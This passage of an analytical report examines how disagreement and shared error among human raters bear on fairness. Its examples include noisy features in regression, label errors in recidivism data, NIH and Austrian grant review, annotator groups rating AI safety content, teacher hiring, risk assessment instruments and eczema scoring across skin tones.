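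Let z be a person's true feature and x = z + u the rating, where u is a random error. If a developer uses linear regression to predict an outcome from x, the formula gives x less weight than z deserves, because some of the variation in x is only error. With a single feature, the weight shrinks by the factor

Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u))

This is the same ratio as the ICC, calculated for both groups together. The less reliable the ratings are, the more the formula pulls everyone's prediction towards the overall average. This disadvantages a group whose true average is far from the overall average, at least if a high prediction is desirable.

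In one of their examples, the outcome simply equals z. The larger group, with two thirds of the people, has an average of 1 and the smaller group an average of 4. The variance of z across everyone is 8/3 and the variance of the errors is 1, so the factor is 8/11, or about 0.73. The best linear formula is then

prediction = 0.55 + 0.73x

The average prediction for the larger group is 1.27, which is 0.27 too high. The average for the smaller group is 3.45, which is 0.55 too low. Predictions that are too low would hurt the smaller group if z were knowledge of a subject and the prediction decided university admission, but would benefit it if z were risk.

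The errors here have the same variance in both groups, so two raters would disagree as much about one group as the other. A reliability study would find no difference in reliability between the groups, even though the predictions are systematically too low for one and too high for the other. Equal reliability isn't evidence that rating errors do equal harm.

Khani and Liang show that letting the formula use group membership removes the average error in both groups but introduces a different kind of unfairness. In the example, two people with the same true feature would get predictions 1.8 points apart on average if they belonged to different groups. This violates Dwork and colleagues' condition under any measure of similarity that treats the two people as alike. If the groups later became alike, the gap in average error would also take longer to close, shrinking only as the developer retrained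 the formula on new data, whereas it would vanish immediately under the formula that ignores group membership.

Khani and Liang then added noise to three real datasets, which they used to predict crime rates in American communities, law students' grades and secondary school students' grades. When the formula ignored group membership, noise widened the gap in average error between racial groups in both datasets where they compared race. It also widened the gap between the sexes among secondary school students, but not among law students, where men and women had similar averages. These results fit the theory, although the datasets don't meet all its assumptions. Khani and Liang point out that collecting more data of the same quality won't solve the problem, and suggest measuring features repeatedly to estimate the noise and correct for it. For ratings by people, that would mean getting second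 ratings.

A formula can also be slightly wrong because the developer had too little data to estimate it precisely. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds that this estimation error can raise prediction errors by different amounts in two groups that share a formula.

Equal noise doesn't always widen the gap between groups. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, study noise that developers add deliberately to protect people's privacy, but the mathematics is the same for random rating errors with a normal distribution. They measure how well the best possible classifier could separate people with an outcome from people without it in each group. If the feature has variance σ² and the averages of the two sets of people are m apart, then after adding noise with variance η² the separability is

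m² / (8(σ² + η²))

In an example that Nichani and colleagues use to illustrate a widening gap, separability without noise is 5.76 in one group and 4.50 in the other. Noise with a variance of 1 reduces these figures to 4.93 and 1.05, which roughly triples the gap. The second group loses far more separability because its feature has a very small variance, so the same noise is much larger relative to it.

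In another of their examples, separability without noise is 0.42 in one group and 11.52 in the other, and adding noise with a variance of about 2.04 lowers it to 0.34 in both. They present such cases as evidence that privacy can improve fairness, but the gap closes mainly because outcomes in the second group become almost as hard to predict as those in the first. Nobody would call this an improvement if careless rating had caused it.

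### Errors in outcomes and in group membership

Like ratings, outcome labels such as whether someone reoffended can be wrong. Developers need these labels to train a formula and test its accuracy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that recidivism can't be measured directly, so rearrest has to stand in for it. Police never arrest some people who reoffend.

Errors in features and errors in labels require different studies. An error in a feature can change that person's own prediction, and a second rating can reveal it. An error in a label can distort the formula that a developer fits for everyone, and also its measured accuracy. Two officers could agree perfectly in their ratings of every offender even if the arrest records missed many more offences in one group than in the other.

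Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study what happens when developers try to make a classifier fair using wrong labels. They consider "equal odds", which requires two groups to have the same true positive rate (the share of reoffenders predicted "high") and the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders predicted "high"). In one experiment, they reversed 30 percent of the women's labels in an income dataset, left the men's labels correct, and then required equal true positive rates. Accuracy fell from 92 to 88 percent for women and from 80 to 73 percent for men, so the requirement also harmed the group with correct labels.

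They also prove that equal odds on the recorded labels ensures equal odds on the true labels if labels are wrong equally often in both groups. If the error rates differ, the gap in odds on the true labels is proportional to the difference between those rates. However, their proof assumes that the prediction is unrelated to the true outcome once the recorded label is known, which is hard to accept for an instrument that can predict reoffending.

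Without that assumption, label errors can do harm even when they are equally frequent in both groups. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another, and police miss a fifth of the reoffenders in each group, regardless of their features. Measured against the arrest records, the instrument has a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, so it appears to satisfy equal odds.

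In the first group, 600 people have no recorded rearrest, and 120 of them were predicted "high". Of those 120, 80 had reoffended, so the instrument was wrong about 40 of the 500 people who did not reoffend, or 8 percent. In the second group, 840 people have no recorded rearrest, and 168 of them were predicted "high". Of those 168, 32 had reoffended, so the instrument was wrong about 136 of the 800 people who did not reoffend, or 17 percent. Label errors were equally frequent in both groups, but the actual false positive rate is about twice as high in the group where fewer people reoffend.

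Records of group membership can be wrong too, particularly when an organisation guesses people's race from other information. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that such errors mix the groups' results and, under certain conditions, always make the groups look more alike. A reliability gap can look smaller for the same reason. If officers disagree about 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, and a tenth of the people recorded in each group really belong to the other, the measured rates will be about 19 and 11 percent, so the gap will appear to be 8 percentage points instead of 10.

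## What disagreement shows about error, and what it hides

If two officers disagree about whether a man has ever been convicted of assault, one of them is wrong, but they can also agree and both be wrong, for example because they read the same mistaken entry in his file. Comparing two ratings therefore reveals only some errors, and the errors it misses may be more common in one group than in another.

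Officer r makes a representation error about person i when the features r records, x_r(i), differ from i's true features, x*(i). The true features don't depend on the officer, so if officers r and s record different features for i (x_r(i) ≠ x_s(i)), at least one of them has made a representation error.

### How much error a second rating can reveal

Take a feature with only two values, such as whether someone has a conviction for assault. Let e_r and e_s be the shares of people about whom each officer is wrong, and let c be the share about whom both are wrong. Two wrong officers give the same answer, because there is only one wrong answer to give. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

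(e_r − c) + (e_s − c) = e_r + e_s − 2c

Suppose each officer is wrong about 10 percent of the men, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong about the same 20 percent of the women because they rely on the same faulty files.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Each officer's error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Both officers wrong | 1% | 20% |
| Officers disagree | 18% | 0% |

The women's records contain twice as many errors as the men's, yet a reliability study would find perfect agreement on the women's records and much lower agreement on the men's.

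By the same formula, the officers' average error rate is c plus half the rate of disagreement. Disagreement about 18 percent of people therefore means an average error rate of at least 9 percent. The disagreement sets no useful upper limit on the error rate, because c could have almost any value.

Real records probably contain both kinds of error. Suppose officers each miscopy the file for 10 percent of people in each group, independently of each other, and the file itself is wrong for 10 percent of the women and none of the men. The officers disagree on 18 percent of each group, so there is no reliability gap. But each officer's record is wrong for 18 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men.

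Adding raters doesn't correct errors that the raters share. In the first example, the majority of three officers would be wrong about only 2.8 percent of the men, but still about 20 percent of the women. To find the errors about the women, someone would have to check a sample of records against a source that the officers hadn't used, such as the court's register.

### When records distort one group more than another

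Many features that matter for a decision cannot be checked against a register. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) call the features on which a decision should rest the "construct space" and the recorded features the "observed space". For instance, a college might want to admit applicants who persevere but have only their answers to a survey about perseverance. Friedler and colleagues define fairness in terms of the construct space. If two people are within a distance ε of each other in that space, their outcomes must be within ε′ of each other.

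This definition covers errors that raters share, which a comparison between two raters does not. Suppose two men have the same history, with no convictions, but both officers record a conviction for the first man. The men are alike in the construct space but may get different predictions. Nobody could detect this error from the ratings alone.

Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for cases where recording distorts the distances between groups much more than the distances within them. If a test took 50 points off the score of every member of one group, the distances between its members would stay the same, but they would all move relative to everyone else. Their example is the SAT, an American college admissions test. They cite research finding that the verbal questions functioned differently for African American test takers, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of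 ability. Two clerks who marked the same multiple-choice answer sheet with the same key would still agree on the score, so their agreement would not reveal such a bias.

They consider random errors easier to deal with, since ordinary statistical methods for noisy data can handle them. That seems too optimistic, because Khani and Liang showed that equal random errors can make predictions too low for one group and too high for another. But the distinction does explain why a reliability study detects errors that vary from rater to rater and misses a distortion that all the raters share.

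Friedler and colleagues argue that guaranteeing fairness requires an assumption about the construct space, because it can't be observed. One option, "what you see is what you get", assumes that the records nearly match the true features. Another, "we're all equal", assumes that the groups have nearly the same true features, or that the decision should treat them as if they did. Disagreement between two ratings of the same person can count against the first assumption, but agreement is much weaker evidence for it. If recorded and true features are on the same scale and two records of one man differ by 0.2, at least one of them must be off by at least 0.1.

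*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) draws a similar distinction in the language of social science. It discusses how researchers measure constructs, which are things they can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or an offender's risk of reoffending. It compares a measurement's reliability to low variance and its validity to the absence of statistical bias. Its example of poor reliability is an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, a difference large enough to show that something was wrong.

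A lack of validity can be harder to notice. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study in which both men and women overstated their height on dating websites, but men did so more often and by more. Two people who read the same profile would write down the same height, so comparing their answers would not reveal this error, which depends on gender.

Agreement between instruments can mislead in the same way. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but arrests are an imperfect proxy for reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to correlate with those of other instruments that rely on arrests, and warn that this correlation could create a false sense of security.

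They leave inter-rater reliability out of their framework because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. This seems a mistake for risk assessment, since many of the formula's inputs are officers' judgements.

### The gap between Black and White applicants at the NIH

Grant review offers an example of a group difference that agreement statistics can miss. In *NIH peer review*, Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) studied applications from 2014 to 2016 for the R01, an NIH research grant. Typically, three reviewers score each application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria and overall. A panel then discusses roughly the better-scoring half of the applications. The success rate was 10.2 percent for Black applicants and 18.5 percent for White applicants.

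Erosheva and colleagues matched 890 applications from Black applicants with 1,676 similar ones from White applicants, based on gender, career stage, type of degree, area of science and several other characteristics. Black applicants' overall scores were still 0.47 points worse on average, or 0.35 points worse after further adjustments for factors such as funding history. The researchers consider 0.3 points substantial near the funding cut-off, where it can move an application from the 15th to the 20th percentile.

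Measuring agreement separately for each group may not reveal such a gap, because the same deduction by every rater changes only the group's mean. If every reviewer scored every Black applicant 0.47 points worse, the error variance, between-person variance and ICC for Black applicants would stay the same, apart from rounding.

The 0.47-point gap between the groups was small compared with ordinary disagreement. The study's variance estimates imply that two reviewers of the same application would differ by about 1.6 points on average. The NIH averages several reviewers' scores, which reduces the errors behind this disagreement but not the gap. With three reviewers instead of one, the standard deviation of the errors falls from about 1.4 to 0.8 points. The assigned reviewers' scores also varied less after panel discussion, but the final scores still differed by race.

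The gap in overall scores was already present in the scores for the five individual criteria. Black applicants received worse average scores on all five, and the overall gap fell to 0.01 points when Erosheva and colleagues controlled for these scores. They had suspected that the gap arose when reviewers combined the criterion scores into an overall score.

This shows where the gap arises, but not whether the reviewers were wrong. The study mentions several possible causes, which could act together: implicit racial preferences, a low priority for topics that Black researchers choose more often, differences in research output, and unequal access to mentors and networks earlier in people's careers. If racial preferences made reviewers underrate equally good proposals, that would be a representation error that many reviewers share. If earlier disadvantages made some proposals weaker, the scores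 might be accurate and the unfairness would have occurred earlier. Data on how often reviewers agree can't settle whether the gap reflects a difference in quality, as someone who believes that "what you see is what you get" would conclude, or a distortion, as someone who believes that "we're all equal" would.

The model also assumes that the errors vary equally for both groups, so it doesn't test whether reviewers disagree more about Black applicants than about White ones.

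### When nobody has made a mistake

So far, this report has treated disagreement as a sign of error, though an incomplete one. The philosopher Carole Lee, a co-author of the NIH study, questions this in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012). She argues that reviewers can disagree in "normatively appropriate" ways about how to interpret and apply the criteria. Researchers who measure reliability overlook this, she says, when they treat low agreement as damning for peer review, as they often do. The title refers to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists can share standards and still reasonably apply them differently.

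The NIH's rules allow for this. Reviewers may weigh the five criteria as they see fit, and an application needn't be strong on all of them. Suppose, for simplicity, that two reviewers consider only significance and approach, and both give a proposal a 2 for significance and a 5 for approach. One puts 70 percent of the weight on significance and arrives at 2.9. The other puts 70 percent on approach and arrives at 4.1. They agree about the proposal's strengths and weaknesses and have followed the instructions, but their overall scores differ by 1.2 points.

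The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much NIH reviewers disagree because they weight the criteria differently. When the model includes the criterion scores, the variance between reviewers of the same application falls by about four fifths. Different weights could explain at most the remaining fifth, unless reviewers choose their overall score first and adjust the criterion scores to fit. Most of the disagreement is thus about the criterion scores themselves. Some of that may also be legitimate by Lee's standard, because reviewers can reasonably differ over what counts as innovative, but the data can't separate such differences from careless reading.

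Reviewers who choose their own weights can also introduce bias. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, argues that favouring some criteria over others can produce problematic patterns in what research gets published and funded. A reviewer might count a weak approach more heavily against a Black applicant than against a White one. The NIH study tested for this and found a small difference of that kind. Across all five criteria, however, differences in weighting rarely changed an expected overall score by as much as 0.1 points.

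Principled disagreement can still be a serious problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the study of mental health experts who followed different clinical schools, only about 27 percent of the variance in ratings came from differences between the AI responses. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. Perhaps none of them made a mistake, but a developer who hired only one of them would get different safety ratings depending on which expert they chose.

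### How much the rater's own group matters

The case for keeping disagreement is strongest when annotators judge whether a text or image is offensive or unsafe. Developers often reduce these judgements to a majority vote, then train or test AI systems on the result. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) object in *GRASP* that this pushes minority perspectives aside. If most members of a small group find a post insulting and most other people don't, the majority label is "not offensive", and the developer never learns that the group disagreed.

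To find such patterns, they divide the agreement within a group of raters by the group's agreement with everyone else. They measure both with versions of Krippendorff's alpha. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they shuffle the raters' demographic details many times and recalculate the ratio each time.

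In one of their datasets, 104 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, applied the measure to AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of nearly equal size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 ratings for each of 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. These are some of the results:

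| What they rated | Group of raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | White men | 0.22 | 0.17 | 1.26 |
| Conversations | White women | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Conversations | Asian women | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Images | Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Images | Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Images | White raters | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| Images | Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
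| Images | Black raters aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |

In the table, only the ratios for White men, Black raters and young Black raters remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The conversation results also come from very small groups, with nine White men and nine Asian women. The White men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". This could reflect a distinct perspective or a failure to notice problems, and the ratio can't show which.

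Whether raters were women or men made little difference by itself for either the conversations or the images. In the second dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues used, 4,309 people from 21 countries judged social media posts. The ratios for women and men were again close to 1, but the ratio for people of other genders was 2.17, one of the highest in the study. That group had only about 40 people. Region also mattered. The ratio was 1.31 for North Americans and 1.36 for people from sub-Saharan Africa.

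Rastogi and colleagues conclude that groups defined by several characteristics are more cohesive than broader groups. This is true of young Black raters, but in five of the 15 combinations of age and ethnicity, members agreed less with each other than with outsiders. Even among young Black raters, agreement was only 0.33, so they still disagreed a great deal. Overall agreement was 0.24, but it would probably be higher for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

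The groups also differed in how harshly they rated. When a woman and a man rated how harmful an image was to them personally, the probability that the woman gave the higher score was 0.55. For a Black and a White rater, the probability that the Black rater gave the higher score was 0.57. These modest differences can change the label an image gets. In simulations with five raters per image, using 450 images chosen to cover bias, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the remaining raters considered safe.

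The image study also contains a case of agreement that may partly reflect shared error. Raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers all judged 307 of those 450 images to be safe, but all three missed many images that involved bias, compared with the diverse raters.

Calling that an error assumes that the diverse raters set the standard, and the choice of standard can change which group looks unreliable. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested on the same images whether a group's higher scores went with more severe violations. Groups of Black raters did worst when the researchers measured severity by the other raters' judgements, but Latino and East Asian groups did worst when they measured it by the trained raters' guidelines. An agency that dropped "unreliable" raters would therefore exclude different people depending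 on its standard, and Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

Judgements of fairness themselves depend on who makes them. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar online comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and not the other. At least ten people judged each of the 1,500 pairs, which were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

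Age, politics and education affected annotators' own opinions. The odds of accepting different treatment were 15 percent lower for annotators aged 38 or over than for younger ones, and 21 percent lower for those with only a high school education than for graduates. Neither gender nor race had a detectable effect on these opinions, though white annotators differed slightly from others in their guesses about what the average American would say.

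These annotators were in effect judging which comments count as similar, and individual fairness needs that judgement to define its distance d. A regulator who built d from such answers would get a somewhat different measure from older annotators than from younger ones. Lerner and colleagues also tested another way to combine the answers, training separate models on different groups' guesses about the average American and giving each model one vote. This predicted the answers significantly better than a single model trained on everyone for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none.

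None of these studies establishes which disagreements are worth keeping. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a way to separate valuable differences in perspective from problems such as poor training. A disagreement between groups isn't necessarily legitimate, since members of a group can share prejudices as well as insights.

### Which ratings the fairness argument covers

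The argument that disagreement is unfair to the individual applies most clearly to facts about a person, such as convictions or diplomas. If officers disagree about those, at least one has made a mistake, and the prediction about that person may depend on which officer assessed them.

Räz's proposition also applies to judgements that may have no single correct answer, such as how impulsive someone is, because it concerns whether two predictions for the same person differ, whatever the reason. Two officers may have equally sensible ideas of impulsivity, but if a man would stay in prison under one and be released under the other, he can still object that his freedom depended on which officer was on duty.

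Training officers to find the right answer makes sense as a remedy only if a right answer exists. If none exists, an agency could adopt one definition for everybody, or send each case to several raters with different views and combine their scores. The second option keeps the disagreement but gives everyone a similar mix of raters. The NIH partly does this by using three reviewers, although another three might still weigh the criteria differently.

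The argument doesn't cover annotators who report their own reactions to a text or an image. No person receives two different ratings, and two annotators can both be right about what offends them. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful an image was to them and also how harmful other people would find it. The second question has a factual answer, at least in principle, so raters who answer it differently can't all be right. The difference between women and men was smaller on that question, with a probability of 0.52 compared with 0.55 on the first.

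Once a platform uses such judgements to decide how to treat someone, the fairness argument applies again. If a moderator deletes a woman's comment that a colleague would have left up, her treatment depends on who was on duty. When writing its rules, a platform can consult annotators who disagree and still require moderators to apply those rules the same way to everyone.

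## What studies of human raters have found

Few studies directly compare reliability between racial or gender groups. The best ones come from grant review, because funding agencies already collect several ratings of each proposal. In most other fields there is usually only one rating, so researchers have to arrange a second themselves.

Many studies that look relevant compare only average scores. Recruiters could give women and men the same average score while disagreeing with each other twice as much about the women, so averages can't show whether reliability differs between groups.

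### Women and men in grant review

In the largest comparison, Mutz and colleagues analysed 23,414 reviews of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund from 1999 to 2009. Women submitted 1,473 of the proposals and men submitted 6,856. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single review was 0.26, with a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 0.28, so reviewers often disagreed about both women's and men's proposals.

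The applicant's gender had no detectable effect on the ICC. In the model that let both the ICC and the total variance differ between groups, the estimates imply an ICC of 0.21 for women and 0.23 for men. The 95 percent interval for this difference, calculated roughly from the published standard errors, runs from 0.06 lower for women to 0.02 higher.

The total variance of the ratings was also nearly the same for women and men. Together, the two results imply that women's error variance was 2 or 3 percent larger than men's, with an interval from about 6 percent smaller to 12 percent larger. This assumes that the two estimates are independent, which may not be quite true. Two reviewers of a typical proposal would differ by about 15 points on the 100-point scale. Even at the top of the interval, that difference would be less than one point larger for a woman's proposal than for a man's.

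This null result is much stronger than most findings of "no significant difference", because the sample was large enough to detect a tiny difference in average ratings. Women's average rating was about 0.7 points lower than men's, which is very little on this scale.

However, the model compares women and men of the same age who asked for similar sums in the same research area. Reliability differed far more between research areas than between genders. The ICC was 0.32 in the humanities and 0.18 in the biosciences, and their intervals didn't overlap. If women applied more often in areas where reviewers agree less, they would face more disagreement as a group, and the adjusted estimate wouldn't reflect it. The analysis didn't include applicants' race.

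The NIH data that Martinková and colleagues analysed seem at first to contradict the Austrian result. They cover 1,310 men and 574 women who applied for research grants. The ratings are reviewers' preliminary scores for the investigator, one of the five NIH criteria. These data are more relevant than most grant data because reviewers were rating the applicant and not just the project.

With gender as the only explanatory variable, the Bayes factor in favour of a difference in error variance was 7.25, conventionally considered moderate evidence. In the model that fitted best by this method, the single-rater ICC was 0.36 for men and 0.33 for women, and the whole gap came from larger errors in rating women. The rounded ICCs imply that the error variance was 10 to 20 percent larger for women, so two reviewers' scores would typically be 5 to 10 percent further apart for a woman than for a man.

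Even here, the ICC alone would have been a poor guide, because the evidence for a gap between men and women was in the error variance. When Martinková and colleagues averaged over all eight models to account for uncertainty about which was right, the difference in the ICC shrank to 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.06. In the most complicated model, women's ICC was slightly higher than men's.

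The evidence for a gender difference in error variance disappeared when career stage was added to the model, with the Bayes factor falling to 0.55. The estimated ratio of the two genders' error standard deviations was 0.98, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.00. For career stage, the Bayes factor was about 10¹⁷ and the ratio was 0.78. Two reviewers' ratings would therefore differ by about 28 percent more for a less experienced applicant than for an experienced one, but by only about 2 percent more for a woman than for a man at the same career stage.

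A Bayes factor of 0.55 is very weak evidence that gender makes no difference, because the data favour that conclusion by a factor of only 1.8. Martinková and colleagues repeated the analysis with different prior expectations about the size of the difference. They found strong evidence against a large difference in error variance between women and men at the same career stage, but no evidence either way about a small one, so the study doesn't show that there is no difference.

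Even if career stage explains the gap, the women in the sample still got less consistent scores than the men.

These data came from an NIH study of Black and White applicants. The same method could compare reviewers' errors for those two groups, but Martinková and colleagues looked only at gender and career stage.

The same study also included a much smaller dataset from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), in which 25 women and 47 men each received three ratings of overall merit. The averaged ICC was 0.40 for women and 0.35 for men, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.08 to 0.30. The Bayes factor was 3.52 in favour of equal error variances.

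The sample is too small to decide whether the groups differ, though that result sounds like moderate evidence for equality. In simulations, the method usually missed a true difference with 25 people per group. For a standard F test on a sample like this one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, one group's error variance would need to be about twice the other's. The AIBS data are compatible with both the Austrian null result and a gap several times larger than the one at the NIH.

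### Hiring

The clearest reliability gap in hiring is between insiders and outsiders, not between race or gender groups. In the Spokane public schools data described earlier, Martinková and colleagues found ICCs of 0.51 for insiders and 0.42 for outsiders. The data cover 1,090 applicants to 54 schools, with 2,322 ratings of insiders and 1,152 of outsiders.

Each application received up to 6 points on each of nine criteria, such as training, classroom management and interpersonal skills. The standard error of a single rating was larger for outsiders on all nine criteria, but the ICC was lower for outsiders on only eight. The exception was certificates and education, where the ICC was 0.42 for outsiders and 0.36 for insiders, although raters made slightly larger errors about outsiders (0.91 points compared with 0.87). Anyone who looked only at the ICC for this criterion would have wrongly concluded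 that raters made larger errors about insiders.

Outsiders were at a disadvantage because their scores were lower as well as less dependable. The gap in scores was about 3 points out of 54 after the researchers adjusted for experience or licensing test scores. Among applicants who went on to teach in the state, it was about 4 points after adjusting for how much their pupils later improved in mathematics or reading.

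Martinková and colleagues suggest that the recommendation letters explain both. An insider's letters usually come from people who know what the district wants, and the raters may know the letter writers or have seen the applicant teach. An outsider's letters may leave out some criteria, so each rater has to guess. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it, for example by comparing the letters.

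A gap like this can indirectly produce a small gender gap. Women received about 77 percent of the ratings given to insiders and 67 percent of those given to outsiders, so men were more often outsiders. Even if gender made no difference to raters, this imbalance would make the error variance about 2 percent larger for men. The effect is negligible in Spokane, but it could be substantial where one racial group has far fewer connections to the raters.

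The study's proposed remedy is to use more raters for outsiders. The average of three ratings would have an ICC of 0.76 for insiders and 0.68 for outsiders. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, outsiders would need four or five raters to reach 0.76.

An applicant's race and gender are usually obvious in video interviews, though raters of written applications may not think much about them. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 646 people who recorded answers to six questions for a fictitious management traineeship. The sample included 309 men, 309 women and 28 non-binary people. By ethnicity, 467 participants were White, 73 Black, 46 Hispanic and 30 Asian, with the rest in other groups or undisclosed.

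At least three trained psychologists rated each participant's personality, and at least two professional recruiters rated each participant's suitability for the job. The recruiters' agreement on overall interview performance was modest, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.38 when differences in harshness counted as disagreement and 0.58 when they didn't. The psychologists' agreement was mostly higher, especially on extraversion.

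These figures are for the whole sample. Zhang and colleagues tested for what they call demographic fairness only by comparing average ratings between groups. Gender explained about 2 percent of the variance in interview performance, and ethnicity about half a percent, which wasn't statistically significant. Neither result shows how much the recruiters disagreed about the members of each group.

The design still allows a test of whether error variance differs between groups. With three ratings per person, comparing the 309 women with the 309 men would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an error variance 1.25 times as large in one group. For the White and Black participants, the ratio would have to be about 1.4 for the same chance. Anyone with the individual raters' scores could run both tests in an afternoon, so it is a little frustrating that a section on fairness doesn't include them.

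### Offenders

Risk assessment is the field where a reliability gap might matter most, but researchers there have rarely measured inter-rater reliability. Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 53 American publications on 19 risk assessment instruments. Räz reports that only two of the 53 gave any figures for inter-rater reliability, which the reviewers called perhaps one of their most striking findings. Räz also quotes another critic, Baird, who complains that much of the evidence offered for reliability concerns internal consistency, meaning how well the items of a questionnaire correlate with one another. A questionnaire can have excellent internal consistency even if two officers would fill it in quite differently for the same person.

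Räz, for example, found only one reliability study of COMPAS, which tested whether people got the same result when assessed a second time. The developers of COMPAS announced two studies of agreement between raters, but he found no sign that anyone had completed or published them.

Räz also looked for studies that might have compared groups, and as of 2024 he knew of none that had found a systematic difference in inter-rater reliability. This isn't a null result like the Austrian one, because almost nobody had made the comparison. The studies he describes came close in several ways:

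| Study | What it compared between groups | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Holtfreter and Cupp, a review of the LSI-R questionnaire for women | Few studies of women alone; one found high agreement for young women | How women compare with men |
| Lowder and colleagues, on two instruments | Accuracy of predictions by race | Reliability by race, since they reported it only for everyone together |
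| Jimenez and colleagues, on the LS/CMI, a related instrument | Scores of majority and minority offenders | Whether raters agreed equally often about both |
| Venner and colleagues, on an instrument for young people | Signs of cultural bias among raters | The same |

Jimenez and colleagues found that minority offenders had higher scores on seven of eight risk factors, and found no evidence that racial bias in the ratings was responsible. That conclusion is about average scores, not about how consistently officers rated each group.

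The high percentage agreement for young women can't show a gender gap in either direction without a figure for young men from the same raters.

Räz suspects that there are so few studies because second ratings take time. Rating one person with COMPAS reportedly takes between 10 and 60 minutes, and correctional facilities have other work to do. But a useful study seems manageable for a large agency. Suppose officers disagree about 10 percent of men and 20 percent of women. An agency would need second ratings of about 200 men and 200 women for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Those ratings would take between 67 and 400 hours, plus time to train people and arrange interviews.

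A comparison between racial groups would take about as many ratings if the gap were equally large, but a smaller gap would take more. To distinguish 10 percent from 15 percent, the agency would need nearly 700 people in each group.

### Eczema and skin colour

Doctors rate the severity of eczema partly by how red the skin is, and redness is harder to see on dark skin. This makes eczema the likeliest place to find a reliability gap with an obvious physical cause. The studies compare ratings by skin colour, which isn't the same as race, but they address racial differences in reliability more directly than most medical studies do.

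Zhao, Wijayanti and colleagues (2015), in *The reliability and validity of outcome measures for atopic dermatitis*, asked five clinicians to rate full-body photographs of 18 patients in Sydney. (Atopic dermatitis is the commonest kind of eczema.) The clinicians used four severity scores, known as EASI, oSCORAD, TIS and SASSAD. They also rated how dark each patient's skin was from 0 to 10, and the researchers sorted the patients into three groups by the average of these ratings. The ICCs were:

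| Severity score | No pigmentation (7 patients) | Mild (7 patients) | High (4 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASI | 0.64 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| oSCORAD | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.09 |
| TIS | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| SASSAD | 0.67 | 0.34 | −0.07 |

The results for the darkest group look very poor. The researchers concluded that all four scores may be unreliable for very dark skin and warned against having different doctors assess the same dark-skinned patient at different times.

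The EASI result for the darkest group is doubtful. The study's text gives −0.054, with an interval of −0.20 to 0.66, but a table in the same paper gives 0.509, with an interval of 0.300 to 0.731. The table has the same three numbers in two rows for the whole sample of 18 patients, so somebody probably copied them into the wrong place. The table's interval is also implausibly narrow for a group of four patients, and the wider one in the text is more typical of a group that small.

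A greater problem is that a negative ICC can have several explanations. It arises when patients' average scores are closer together than the clinicians' disagreements alone would lead one to expect. The four darkest patients therefore had very similar average scores on every measure. With only four patients, this could be because their eczema was about equally severe, because the clinicians couldn't see the differences between them, or because of chance.

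The study contains a second measure of disagreement that points in a different direction. For each patient, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the five clinicians' scores by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. They did this separately for redness and for the rest of the score. The ranges below cover the four severity scores:

| Part of the score | No pigmentation | Mild | High |
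|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | 0.20–0.58 | 0.25–0.36 | 0.85–1.01 |
| Everything else | 0.53–0.81 | 0.28–0.66 | 0.33–0.53 |

The clinicians disagreed much more about redness in the darkest patients. For everything else, they disagreed less about the darkest patients than about those with no pigmentation on all four scores. Yet the ICCs for everything else were negative in the darkest group and between 0.30 and 0.56 in the group with no pigmentation. The poor ICCs therefore don't prove that clinicians were generally less consistent about dark skin.

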